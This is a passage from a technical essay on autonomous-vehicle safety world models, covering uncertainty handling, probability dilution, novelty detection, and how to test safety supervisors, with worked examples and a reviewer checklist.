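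They could group the approaches to avoid this. With three kinds of street, four times of day, wet or dry weather, and tall or low parked vehicles, there are 48 groups with an average of 625 approaches each. The upper limit for a group of that size is 3/625 = 0.0048, only about half the 0.01 they started with. They also need to know which attributes matter, and they can't learn that from the count.

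The car's own behaviour also affects the data. People may wait at the kerb when they hear a car approaching at 14 m/s but step out in front of one travelling at 8 m/s. A fleet that slows down beside vans therefore collects data on how people respond to slow cars. Passing the same 50 vans on one delivery route 30,000 times is also much weaker evidence than passing 30,000 different vans.

### When poor data make the risk look small

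Another way to handle poor knowledge is to use a wider spread in the calculation, but satellite operators have found that this can make things worse. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains an effect called *probability dilution*, in which poorer tracking data lower the calculated probability of a collision.

The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose the ego vehicle will hit anyone within 1 m of the centre of its path, and its software predicts that a pedestrian will be 2 m from the centre when the vehicle arrives. The table shows the probability of a collision for different standard errors in this prediction.

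| Standard error of the predicted position | Calculated probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.3% |
| 1 m | 15.7% |
| 2 m | 24.2% |
| 5 m | 14.6% |
| 10 m | 7.8% |

With a standard error of 10 m, the pedestrian could be almost anywhere, and the car's path covers only a small part of that area. The calculated probability of a collision is therefore low. The arithmetic is correct, and the result would be the right answer if the pedestrian really moved at random over such a distance. But if the spread comes from a dirty sensor, the pedestrian is no safer than before.

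The effect is extreme for satellites. Balch and colleagues show that if the uncertainty about two satellites' positions is ten times their combined size, the calculated probability that they miss each other will always be at least 99.5%, even if they are on a collision course. A NASA group treats encounters with a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. When the uncertainty is 20 times the combined size, this threshold detects 64.8% of head-on collisions, and above about 34 times it detects none. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the right threshold depends on the quality of the data in each encounter.

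They trace the effect to the rule that any probability not assigned to "collision" must go to "no collision", so missing evidence counts as evidence of safety. Their *false confidence theorem* shows that this is general. For any ordinary continuous distribution over a fixed but unknown quantity, some false statement will almost certainly receive a high probability. The proof takes a tiny interval around the true value. The distribution gives that interval very little probability, so the false statement that the value lies outside the interval receives nearly all of the probability.

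How much this matters depends on whether the false statement is important. The claim that a pedestrian is not within a centimetre of their true position is false but harmless. The claim that the pedestrian will not be in the car's path concerns a strip 2 m wide, so the problem affects it only if the error is large compared with 2 m. Errors close to the car are usually smaller than that. However, the standard error for the car ahead in moment A reached 4.2 m after 2.8 s, and the position of a pedestrian who has been out of sight for several seconds can be just as uncertain.

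One remedy is to brake whenever the region where the pedestrian could be, at a chosen confidence, overlaps the car's path. Balch and colleagues show that, for satellites, this rule caps the risk of missing a collision at the level the operator chooses. If the region extends three standard errors either side of the estimate, a standard error of 0.3 m puts the pedestrian between 1.1 m and 2.9 m from the centre of the car's path, and the car may pass. With a standard error of 0.5 m, the region starts at 0.5 m and the car has to brake. Worse data can only enlarge the region, so they can't make a situation look safer. But a car with poor sensors would brake for nearly everyone on the pavement.

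### Futures that the model doesn't contain

Predicting a region of possible positions for a pedestrian still requires a model that includes the pedestrian. Ma and colleagues argue that neither calibration nor a later risk calculation can make up for a missing hazard. A model divides its probability among the futures it contains. Calibration adjusts these probabilities until they match how often each future occurs, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It can't correct for a future the model leaves out, because that future has no probability to adjust.

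Crash records include collisions from every cause, modelled or not, so calibrating the final collision risk against them can correct the total for a fleet while leaving the estimates for individual situations wrong. Suppose a model treats all parked vans alike and predicts one collision per million vans. The records show two per million, because one van in 1,000 sells ice cream and children run out from behind those vans. Doubling every estimate makes the fleet total right. But the true probability at an ice-cream van is about one in 1,000, or 500 times the corrected estimate, and the estimate for every other van is now twice as high as it should be.

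So the objection holds for the fleet's average, but Ma and colleagues' argument holds for a vehicle's decision beside a particular van. The correction also depends on collisions that have already happened.

Engineers could instead reserve some probability for "anything else", as for the unlisted causes of hard braking. But this reserve has no position, speed or direction, so it can make the car more careful everywhere without indicating where to brake. Learned world models can generate futures that no engineer listed, but as Ma and colleagues point out, being able to generate a future doesn't make it credible, so someone still has to decide which ones to take seriously.

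They conclude from this that a model must pass on its limits along with its predictions. A safety filter would receive the predicted consequences, their uncertainty and any unconfirmed premises, and then accept, change or reject the planned action. It would check how recent the observations are, whether the model applies to the location, whether evidence supports the stated risk limits, and whether a backup manoeuvre is possible. If the evidence is insufficient, the car could revise its plan, look for more information, wait or abandon the manoeuvre.

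In moment B, the observations are recent and the street is in the operational design domain. But the evidence doesn't support a tight limit on the probability that somebody steps out, and the backup fails because the car can't stop within 20 m. Those two results are enough to reject passing at 14 m/s.

This works because an engineer has already written down "somebody may be behind a van" as a premise to check. A hazard that nobody has thought of has no premise to check, so the proposal handles doubtful assumptions much better than it handles the fourth gap. Ma and colleagues haven't tested the proposal.

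### Ranges instead of single values

In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems that connect software to physical processes. They found that the main ways of handling uncertainty were run-time monitoring, robust and adaptive control, and probabilistic reasoning. Within probabilistic reasoning, the simplest change is to calculate with a range of probabilities instead of a single value, which statisticians call *imprecise probability*.

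A very wide range is sometimes enough to decide what the car should do. The earlier limit on deaths per van allowed 14 m/s only if the chance of somebody stepping out was below 10⁻⁷. The whole range from 0.0001 to 0.01 is far above that, so the car has to slow down wherever in that range the true value lies.

With a threshold of 0.05 for the expected harm, the critical probability is 0.00125, which is inside the range, so the engineers need another rule. They could use the midpoint, but it is about 0.005 on a linear scale and 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, and these values lead to opposite decisions. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) discusses decision models whose probabilities are only known to lie within a set. A common rule for such models is to choose the action with the best worst case, which for a single threshold means using the upper end of the range.

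Multiplying ranges also widens them quickly. If a risk estimate multiplies five factors and the top of each range is three times the bottom, the top of the resulting range is 243 times the bottom. All this assumes that the true value is inside the range, and experts can be wrong about that too.

*Evidence theory*, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, uses the evidence itself to produce a range from *belief* to *plausibility*. It distributes a total weight of 1, as probability theory does, but it can assign weight to a set of answers without dividing it between them. *Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* (2013) defines the belief in a statement as the sum of all weights that support it, and its plausibility as the sum of all weights that don't contradict it.

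For moment B, engineers might assign 0.0001 to "somebody steps out", 0.99 to "nobody steps out" and the remaining 0.0099 to "either". The belief that somebody steps out is then 0.0001, and its plausibility is 0.01. A camera that can't see behind the van would add weight only to "either", so poor visibility no longer counts as evidence of safety.

Gansch and Adee combine this idea with a Bayesian network for a camera that classifies cars and pedestrians. For a real pedestrian, the output "pedestrian" has a weight of 0.9, and "car or pedestrian" has a weight of 0.05 because the developers aren't sure how well the classifier performs. The classifier therefore recognises between 90% and 95% of pedestrians. They also include objects of unknown type, which make up 10% of the objects in front of the camera and usually go undetected. From their numbers, I calculate that when the camera misses an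 object, the probability that its type is unknown is about 63%. The numbers only illustrate the method, and the weights for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

The usual rule for combining evidence assumes that the sources are independent. If two experts each give 0.9 to "nobody steps out" and 0.1 to "either", the combined weight for "nobody steps out" is 0.99. If both experts relied on the same traffic count, the weight should have stayed at 0.9. Evidence theory also requires a list of possible answers, though a state for unknown objects can cover those not listed.

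A worst-case default goes further and assumes the hidden pedestrian is there. It needs no probability, but it slows the car to 5.3 m/s near the van and protects only against listed hazards.

### Larger margins when the estimate is poor

Instead of assuming the worst all the time, a car could keep a larger margin while it knows little and a smaller one as it learns more. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, built a controller that does this when the ego vehicle merges into a lane or crosses a junction without signals. The unknown quantity is how cooperative or aggressive the other driver is. They convert the variance of that estimate into a value called clarity:

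clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

It is close to 1 when the estimate is good. The controller takes the safety margin in the worst 5% of predicted outcomes and requires it to exceed a fixed minimum plus an extra amount

κ × (1/clarity − 1)

where κ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. If κ were 1 m, a variance of 1 would add 1 m to the required margin and a variance of 0.25 would add 25 cm. The controller also gets a lower cost for actions that improve clarity. In one simulated crossing, the car edges forward, the other vehicle's response makes an aggressive driver more likely, and the estimate becomes more certain while the car completes the crossing.

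Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the controller mattered in 2,880 simulated runs, with different drivers and levels of sensor noise.

| Controller | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed margin | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Seeks information, without the adaptive margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
| Seeks information and adapts its margin | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

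The full controller was much faster than the one with a fixed margin but had nearly twice as many collisions. That trade-off may suit a planner, but the fixed margin looks better for a safety supervisor, whose purpose is to prevent collisions. In a separate comparison with four other methods, the full controller had the fewest collisions, with six against the next best method's seven in 500 merging runs and seven against eight at the junction. Chance could easily explain these differences.

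The method assumes that the other driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter and that the variance correctly reflects the error. If the software misjudges the driver but calculates a low variance, for example because a distracted driver looks cooperative, it will shrink the margin just when the car needs it. The optimisation also penalises violations of the margin rather than forbidding them, which keeps it solvable but means that the margin is not guaranteed. The controller's average computing time was 0.32 s for merging and 0.65 s at the junction, longer than the simulation's time step of 0.1 s. Each simulation contained only two vehicles.

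### Slowing down to see more

An empty parked van has no driver for a car to learn from, but the car can change its speed and position to get a better view. Suppose a person is standing half a metre beyond the far end of the van and 30 cm back from the line of its side. If the car's camera is 2 m out from that line, the person comes into view when the car is 3.3 m from the far end. The car can then stop in time only if it is travelling at 4.0 m/s or less.

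If the car moves one metre further from the van, the person comes into view at 5 m and the car can pass at up to 5.3 m/s. The extra metre also gives the car more time, because the pedestrian has further to walk. This is useful, but far from enough to allow 14 m/s. Looking more carefully won't help much in moment B, because the car can't see behind the van until it has almost reached it.

Creeping forward is more useful at a junction, where a car can stop at the corner, see down the side street and then decide. Ma and colleagues list it as a response to insufficient evidence. It relies on the car having time, the new view revealing what matters and slowing down not creating a greater danger behind the car. It also helps little with a hazard that the software doesn't represent. If the model treats all vans alike, a clearer image of the ice-cream van doesn't change the prediction.

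### Recognising the unfamiliar

Even when nobody has listed a hazard, the car could at least detect that the situation is new. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the current situation with a catalogue of formal descriptions and classes it as novel if it satisfies none of them. An expert can read each description and see why the software raised an alarm, which is difficult with a neural network trained to detect unusual data.

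Their example starts with an empty catalogue on a two-lane motorway, so at first every situation is novel. The experts then add three descriptions, such as the ego vehicle in the right-hand lane with no other car nearby. In simulation, the software recognises these situations and reports others as novel. The software is meant to decide which sensor data to record, because a well-equipped car produces about 5 GB a second. It doesn't intervene in the driving.

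A supervisor would need more than this example, which describes only lanes and cars. If a person walked along the motorway and no other car was nearby, the situation would match the description of an empty road, and the software would report it as known. Known situations can also be dangerous. A parked van beside an empty lane would be in any city catalogue, so the detector would not raise an alarm in moment B.

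False alarms matter more when a detector controls the brakes. If the catalogue covers 99.9% of moments and the software checks ten times a second, it reports up to 36 novelties an hour. That rate is fine for recording data, but a supervisor would have to respond to each report with something mild, such as a lower speed.

Engineers can estimate how much a catalogue of situations is missing with *Good–Turing estimation*, which divides the number of kinds of situation that occurred exactly once in their data by the total number of observations. If 40 kinds appeared once in 10,000 observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about 0.4%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this method to situations that have some data, but too little for a reliable result, and connects it to when a system should abstain. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide situations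 into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are.

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard aims to minimise the unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), developers may not always be able to afford to find enough of them. How many a fleet finds by driving depends on how the remaining risk is distributed. If there are 100 unknown hazards that each occur once in a million hours, a fleet will have met nearly all of them after ten million hours. If there are a million unknown hazards that each occur once in ten billion hours, the total risk is the same, but the fleet will have met only about 1,000 of them in that time, leaving 99.9% undiscovered.

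### Risk from the road and risk from the network

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers should separate the risk posed by the open environment from the risk posed by the AI components themselves. No developer can foresee every situation in an open environment, so engineers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it. It affects a conventionally programmed car just as much, although people often attribute such problems to machine learning. AI components add risk when, for instance, a small change in an image leads to a very different output, or when the training data lack certain classes.

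Their hypothetical example is very close to moment B. A pedestrian is about to step out between parked vehicles, and the car drives on too fast because nobody included hidden areas in its specification. This omission is unrelated to how developers built the software. The remedy is to add hidden areas to the world model and require the car to respond to people in them. The AI-specific requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas follows only after that.

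The distinction helps developers decide where to focus their effort. Suppose 90% of the risk when passing parked vans comes from people no sensor could have seen, and 10% from visible people the network missed. Halving the network's errors would reduce the total risk by only 5%, whereas driving more slowly would reduce both kinds of risk.

In practice, it can be hard to say which part a given crash belongs to. If a network misses a person in an unusual costume, the cause may be that people in an open world wear unexpected things, or that the training data included too few such costumes. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, since the open environment also determines how representative the training data are. They want the standards to separate system-level from AI-specific analysis but still treat them as related, because both can use the same analysis of the road.

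### Should one number decide?

There is a good case for using a single risk estimate. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, argue that a car which limits or minimises its risk naturally keeps a distance that reflects both the uncertainty and the severity of a possible collision. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* holds that engineers can express both chance and lack of knowledge as probabilities and combine them into one estimate. On this view, the distinction helps people understand a system but isn't crucial to the calculation.

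For a single decision, averaging over the possible probabilities is mathematically sound. Suppose the probability that somebody steps out is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average is about 0.005, and the expected harm of one pass is the same as if the probability were known to equal that average.

The two cases differ over many passes. In 1,000 passes, about five people will step out on average in either case. If the probability is known to be about 0.005, the chance that nobody steps out is 0.6%, but if it is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, the chance is 45%. A fleet could therefore have a clean record for a long time and still be taking the higher risk on every street. More evidence is worth gathering in the second case, but the single value of 0.005 doesn't show this.

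The claim about distance also has a limit, because of probability dilution. In the earlier table, a car that accepts a collision probability of up to 10% would have to move away from a pedestrian whose position has a standard error of 1 m, but could stay where it was if the standard error were 10 m. Both probabilities are calculated correctly, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't fix this.

Ma and colleagues object that a single score hides differences that should affect the decision, such as whether the car still has room to swerve if the prediction is wrong. Engineers could include this room in the calculation, but somebody would then have to decide how much room offsets a given increase in the probability of injury, and it will be hard to find evidence for that choice.

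The objection is stronger for hazards that nobody has thought of. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) treats ignorance as a separate category, because neither a probability nor a plausible range is meaningful in that state. A risk estimate that leaves out such hazards is too low by an unknown amount.

Defenders can point out that the alternatives also depend on chosen numbers, such as the ends of a range, the value of κ or the confidence level for a region. A car on the road also cannot avoid deciding, because waiting and slowing down are decisions too, with risks for the people behind.

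Much of this disagreement seems to me to be about how the car should use the estimate. A single estimate does no harm if the car would make the same decision across the plausible range of every input. Otherwise, the car should take the more cautious option until there is better evidence. The estimate should also not override protections that work without it, such as a fixed speed limit beside hidden spaces. That limit would help even children at an ice-cream van that was left out of the model.

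## Testing whether the model can be relied on

Engineers can check a fixed speed limit beside hidden spaces by driving past a few parked vans. The rest of a safety world model is much harder to check because it produces a plausible list of objects and risk estimate ten times a second, and may be wrong only in the rare moments when the car depends on it.

A good score for the camera software doesn't show that the safety world model can be relied on. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar whose participants held that safety belongs to the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component is a contradiction. They wanted to attach metrics to requirements instead. A safety world model has to meet four requirements. Its description must contain the relevant entities, its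 predictions must include the dangerous futures, its risk estimates must match what happens, and the supervisor must intervene in time but not needlessly.

### Measuring the three parts

The usual measure for the description is *recall*, the share of relevant entities that the software found. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians near the lane are each in view for 100 images, and the software misses 2% of these sightings. If the misses are scattered, the tracker fills every gap and loses nobody. But if they all involve the same 20 pedestrians, those people never enter the record. Engineers should therefore count people instead of images, and count a person as found only if the record contains them while the car can still stop, which in the worked example means at least 23.3 m away.

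Engineers can test the prediction by collecting recordings in which a road user did something dangerous and counting how often the predicted futures included it. If the car ahead braked hard in 100 recordings and 90 of the predictions included hard braking, the inclusion rate is 90%. A model that predicted every possible future would score 100%, so engineers also need to report how much of the road the predicted futures cover. The test for reachable sets is stricter, because a single road user outside the set shows that one of the stated limits was wrong.

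Risk estimates should be calibrated, but they should also separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, an ability called *discrimination*. If the car ahead brakes hard in 1% of all approaches to a crossing, a model that always predicts 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it assigns every approach the same risk. The network in the zebra-crossing example is also calibrated, but it predicts 7.5% when somebody is near the crossing and 0.6% when nobody is. Engineers therefore have to measure discrimination separately from calibration.

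### Missed and needless interventions

Suppose a supervisor is tested over 10,000 hours of driving, during which the nominal channel would have caused 100 crashes.

| | Crash would have followed | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor brakes in time | 80 | – |
| Supervisor brakes too late | 15 | – |
| Supervisor brakes needlessly | – | 400 |
| Supervisor does nothing | 5 | All other moments |

The same supervisor looks excellent or poor depending on the measure:

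| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of dangers to which it responded at all | 95% |
| Coverage | Share of crashes that it prevented | 80% |
| Precision | Share of its interventions that responded to a real danger | 19% |
| Needless interventions | Number per hour of driving | One in 25 hours |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless moments with an alarm | About 0.001% |

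The false-alarm rate is so low because the software checks the situation 360 million times in 10,000 hours. Even if each of the 400 needless alarms in that time lasts a second, only 4,000 of those checks are wrong. But the car would make a needless emergency stop every 25 hours, which a passenger and the driver behind would notice.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that take the consequences into account. *Safety gain* is how much safer the monitor makes the system. *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than an ideal one, and *availability cost* is the performance lost by using the monitor. In the example, the safety gain is 80 prevented crashes, the residual hazard is 20 crashes and the availability cost is 400 needless stops. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, the safety gain falls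 to 76. It is negative if a monitor causes more crashes than it prevents.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to aircraft that use cameras for landing. Two monitors together reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but the availability cost rose from zero to 0.275. A third monitor, which had done well in the first experiment, contributed almost nothing once the researchers added defects to the images. A monitor's ranking can therefore depend on the kind of errors in the test.

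For cars, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ideal monitor as one that intervenes only when necessary. *Safe Perception* explains that this is hard to achieve because misses and false alarms usually trade off against each other. A team can therefore improve either figure by moving the threshold. If it reports the detection rate at a low threshold and the false alarms at a high one, the two results come from different versions of the monitor.

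### Recorded traffic, injected faults and silent driving

Recorded traffic is real, easy to reuse and identical for every version of the software, but it doesn't react to the car. If the supervisor brakes at 6 m/s² for 2 s, the ego vehicle ends up 12 m behind the recording car's position, and the camera images no longer match its view. A recording can therefore test the decision to intervene, but hardly anything after it. The labels also usually include only what the sensors or the labellers could see, so if a pedestrian behind a van never came out, failing to detect them won't be counted as a miss. Drones can film such pedestrians from above, but the highD drone recordings cover only motorways.

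Engineers can inject faults in simulation. They might delete a pedestrian from the nominal channel's list, switch an object's class back and forth or add a metre to every distance, then measure whether the supervisor detects the fault and how long it takes. This produces thousands of errors that might take decades to collect on the road. It can't show how often those errors occur in real traffic, and it leaves out errors that nobody thought to inject.

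Simulators also have faults. In the keynote *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026), a software reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, considers the biggest problem to be missed accidents, crashes that would happen on the road but not in the simulator. If a simulator doesn't model glare, a million runs without a crash are no evidence that the vehicle is safe in low sun.

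Popov also doubts that testing a car on a catalogue of difficult scenarios can replace driving. This works only if a car that handles the difficult scenarios needs no tests on the easy ones, and if the catalogue contains every difficult scenario that matters. For EU approval under Regulation 2022/1426, a car must pass every scenario in such a catalogue, in real driving, on a test track or in a simulator. If a car passed 300 scenarios drawn at random from those it will meet, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of all such scenarios, but passing a hand-picked catalogue doesn't support that claim.

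The third setting is silent operation, in which the supervisor runs in real cars but has no access to the brakes. Engineers record when it would have intervened. This is the best test for needless interventions, because the sensors, streets and people are all real. If engineers find none in 3,000 hours, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000 hours.

Silent operation reveals much less about missed dangers, because they are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor catches at least 99% of dangers, engineers need to see it catch 299 in a row. If a danger arises once in 1,000 hours, that takes about 300,000 hours, or 100 cars driving 20 hours a day for five months. Engineers also cannot tell from the log whether braking would have worked, and they may not be able to tell whether an alarm was needless. If a pedestrian runs towards the road but stops at the kerb, the alarm may still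 have been right, because nobody could have known that they would stop.

Accident-free driving can even raise the estimated risk. In an example with invented figures, Popov divides the operational design domain into five kinds of driving conditions, each with its own accident probability per mile. One car was expected to drive 10% of its miles in the most dangerous kind but drove 45 of its first 100 miles there, without an accident. The estimated accident probability fell for each of the five kinds, and an engineer who counted only miles and accidents would have reported an improvement. But the car evidently spends more time in dangerous conditions than assumed, and from Popov's figures its expected accident rate rises from 2.3 to 3.0 per 1,000 miles.

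### Why 99% in tests may be far less on the road

Suppose a supervisor catches 99% of the errors that engineers inject, and the nominal channel makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million hours. An estimate of 10 missed errors per million hours is right only if errors on the road are as easy to catch as the injected ones.

Suppose again that low sun affects both channels, and that the supervisor catches 99.8% of errors in clear conditions but only 60% in low sun. If 2% of the errors injected in the test involved low sun, the supervisor catches 99% of the injected errors overall. On the road, however, half of the nominal channel's errors happen in low sun. Later, a software update removes 90% of the nominal channel's errors in clear conditions.

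| | Errors per million hours | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the test, assuming independence | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| On the road, with the shared weakness | 1,000 | 80% | 201 |
| On the road, after the update | 550 | 64% | 200 |

The supervisor's software is identical in all three rows. The update nearly halves the nominal channel's errors, but almost none of the errors it removes would have caused a crash, because the supervisor already caught them.

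An update can even make the car less safe. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor measured the distance and speed of obstacles with lidar and braked when a crash was imminent. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the drives with the monitor switched on for the last 2 s before each crash, so they knew which crashes it prevented. The table compares two versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

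| | Earlier version | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevents | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

When both were paired with the monitor, the better driver crashed more often than the worse one. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of its remaining errors were ones that the monitor could not. Engineers who assumed that the monitor still prevented 75% of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the true rate.

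The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in a mature vehicle or how often it occurs. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can occur, which is enough to invalidate a safety argument that assumes it can't. The replay method also left out crashes caused by the monitor's own false alarms.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes the same shift in robots that learn to place a cube in a tray. If training removes attempts in which the cube hovers high above the tray, the remaining failures are those in which it hovers just above, and these are harder for a fixed judge to recognise. The paper recommends testing a judge on the failures the current policy produces, keeping test cases close to the boundary between success and failure, and reporting the share of failures the judge misses as well as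 the number.

A change to the vehicle can have the same effect. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tests a safety shield, which overrides a learned controller when necessary, after changes to the vehicle's mass and braking force. With the shield's old settings, collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavier or its brakes were weaker. The updated shield prevented all of these collisions but intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

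Engineers therefore have to retest the nominal channel and the supervisor together whenever either of them or the vehicle changes. This is expensive because results from the 300,000 hours of silent driving can't simply be carried over to a new version. A practical compromise is to run the new nominal channel on the old recordings and in simulation, collect the errors it still makes, and test the supervisor on those.

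### How reliable the last check has to be

Popov and researchers at Intel estimated how much perception errors and monitor failures each contribute to accidents. In their model, a car moves between a few states. It drives normally until a hazard occurs, such as a vehicle braking ahead, and then perceives the hazard correctly, notices it late or overlooks it. Each of these outcomes has a small probability of leading to an accident. They took the frequency of hazards from the highD recordings, about 160 an hour, or one every 22 s.

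In one test, the car perceives every hazard correctly but still has an accident in one case in a million, because its safety monitor fails. Over 9,100 hours it meets about 1.46 million hazards, so the probability of at least one accident is 77%. Popov reports about 0.8, and nearly 1 if the monitor fails ten times as often. (The slide with these results seems to have swapped the two failure rates.)

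Reversing this calculation gives a target for how reliably the car must handle hazards. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) equates matching the average driver in Germany with having fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour. At 160 hazards an hour, the car can fail to handle no more than about one hazard in 16 million.

Popov concludes that unreliable monitors affect safety the most, more than unreliable perception, but this depends heavily on the assumed numbers. At the lower end of Popov's ranges, the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and only about one in 9,000 of those leads to an accident, which gives a 1.6% chance of an accident over the same 9,100 hours. If one overlooked hazard in 100 led to an accident, overlooked hazards would cause as many accidents as the failing monitor. In moment B, if the car overlooks a pedestrian who steps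 out, the chance of an accident is far higher than one in 100.

Popov also finds that it hardly matters how long the car overlooks a hazard, within a range of about one to three seconds. This is largely because the model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed accident probability regardless of duration, although an ego vehicle travelling at 14 m/s covers another 14 m of road with each second of delay. The model also leaves out common causes, such as glare, that make the car overlook a hazard and disable the monitor at the same moment. It is useful for showing how strict the target has to be, but it can't show whether a particular pair of channels meets it.

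### Predicting well and justifying safety

A model can do well in all these tests even if nobody can explain why the car should be safe in future. Zou, a researcher at the University of York, separates prediction, which estimates how the world will develop, from assurance, which gives justified confidence that the car's behaviour will stay acceptable. Assurance has to cover what happens if sensing degrades or an assumption fails. Knowing that crashes are more common in poor visibility isn't enough for assurance, for the same reason that bright lamps at crossings were misleading evidence about hard braking.

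Zou adds that perception, planning, simulation, run-time monitors and the safety argument may each contain different assumptions. In moment B, a simple mismatch would hide the danger and make the combined argument wrong, even if every individual test were correct. If the simulator assumes braking of 8 m/s² where the maker guarantees only 6 m/s², the simulated car stops within 19.3 m, short of the pedestrian 20 m ahead. A real car braking at 6 m/s² would hit them at 6.3 m/s.

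*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model that people can read and software can check. The model records the conditions under which a system can operate safely, and it combines explicit rules, probabilities and causal links. It is meant to help with analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements during design, and with monitoring during the drive.

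For moment B, such a model might link rain to tyre grip, grip to stopping distance, and stopping distance to the highest speed at which the car can stop before the van's edge. An assessor could follow each step. If rain reduces the guaranteed braking from 6 to 4 m/s², this speed falls from 12.8 to 10.8 m/s. If the simulator and the supervisor took their braking value from the same model, the mismatch described above could not arise.

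The proposal makes assumptions visible, but somebody still has to provide evidence for each link and each probability. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples of hazard analysis and requirements for automated driving. These examples don't show that a car using the method has fewer crashes. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are also cautious in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expecting that a combination of extensions to conventional safety assurance may go some way towards closing the gaps.

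### What the standards ask for

No single standard covers a safety world model, so developers have to combine several.

| Standard | Subject | What it means for a safety world model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | An integrity level for the supervisor, and evidence of independence if the argument relies on two channels |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a malfunction | A search for conditions that trigger errors, such as low sun, and tests in known and unknown scenarios |
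| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Safety requirements for each network, suitable training and test data, and monitoring after release |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of automated driving systems as a whole | Requirements that lead from the vehicle's safety goals down to the supervisor, with tests at each level |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for autonomous products | A structured argument with evidence, independent assessment and indicators that show during operation whether the argument still holds |

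These documents mostly list questions for developers to answer and let them decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. ISO 26262 does set a numerical target for random hardware faults, fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour at its strictest level, but a supervisor can fail to account for the space hidden behind a van even when its hardware works perfectly.

Popov criticises ISO 26262 for considering a vehicle's electronic parts instead of the vehicle as a system, and thinks UL 4600 also seems to recommend assessing components without considering the whole vehicle. The criticism of UL 4600 seems too harsh, since the standard asks for a safety case for the complete product. Troubitsyna and colleagues call ISO 21448 notoriously ambiguous about machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published after their seminar, addresses part of that problem.

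Compliance with all five would be good evidence of a careful development process. It wouldn't replace the joint test of both channels, because two components that each meet their requirements can still fail at the same time, for example in glare.

### A checklist for reviewers

The order matters, because a serious failure at one step makes the results of the later steps hard to interpret.

1. Check that the developers have listed the harms and the operational design domain, and that they can trace each tracked entity and attribute back to a harm.
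2. Compare the assumptions in the simulator, the supervisor and the safety case. Braking, reaction time and pedestrian speed should have the same values everywhere, or a documented reason for the difference.
3. Ask how the description records hidden areas, objects of unknown class and people who have just disappeared from view.
4. Ask for recall per person instead of per image, in time to stop, and separately for night, rain, low sun and partly hidden people.
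5. Look at the recorded cases in which somebody did something dangerous, and check how many of the predictions included it. Look for road users who exceeded the stated limits.
6. Check calibration and discrimination in each kind of situation. Then degrade the sensor data and see whether the estimated risk falls. If it does, the car treats missing evidence as safety.
7. Ask for missed, late and needless interventions at the same threshold and for the same software version, with the number of hours or cases behind each figure.
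8. List everything that the two channels share, including sensors, maps, training data and power supply. Ask for tests in which the nominal channel fails because of one of these shared causes.
9. Find out what has changed since those tests. After an update to either channel or a change to the brakes or tyres, the old figure for coverage no longer counts as evidence.
10. Switch off the risk estimate and check which protections still work, such as the speed limit beside parked vans.
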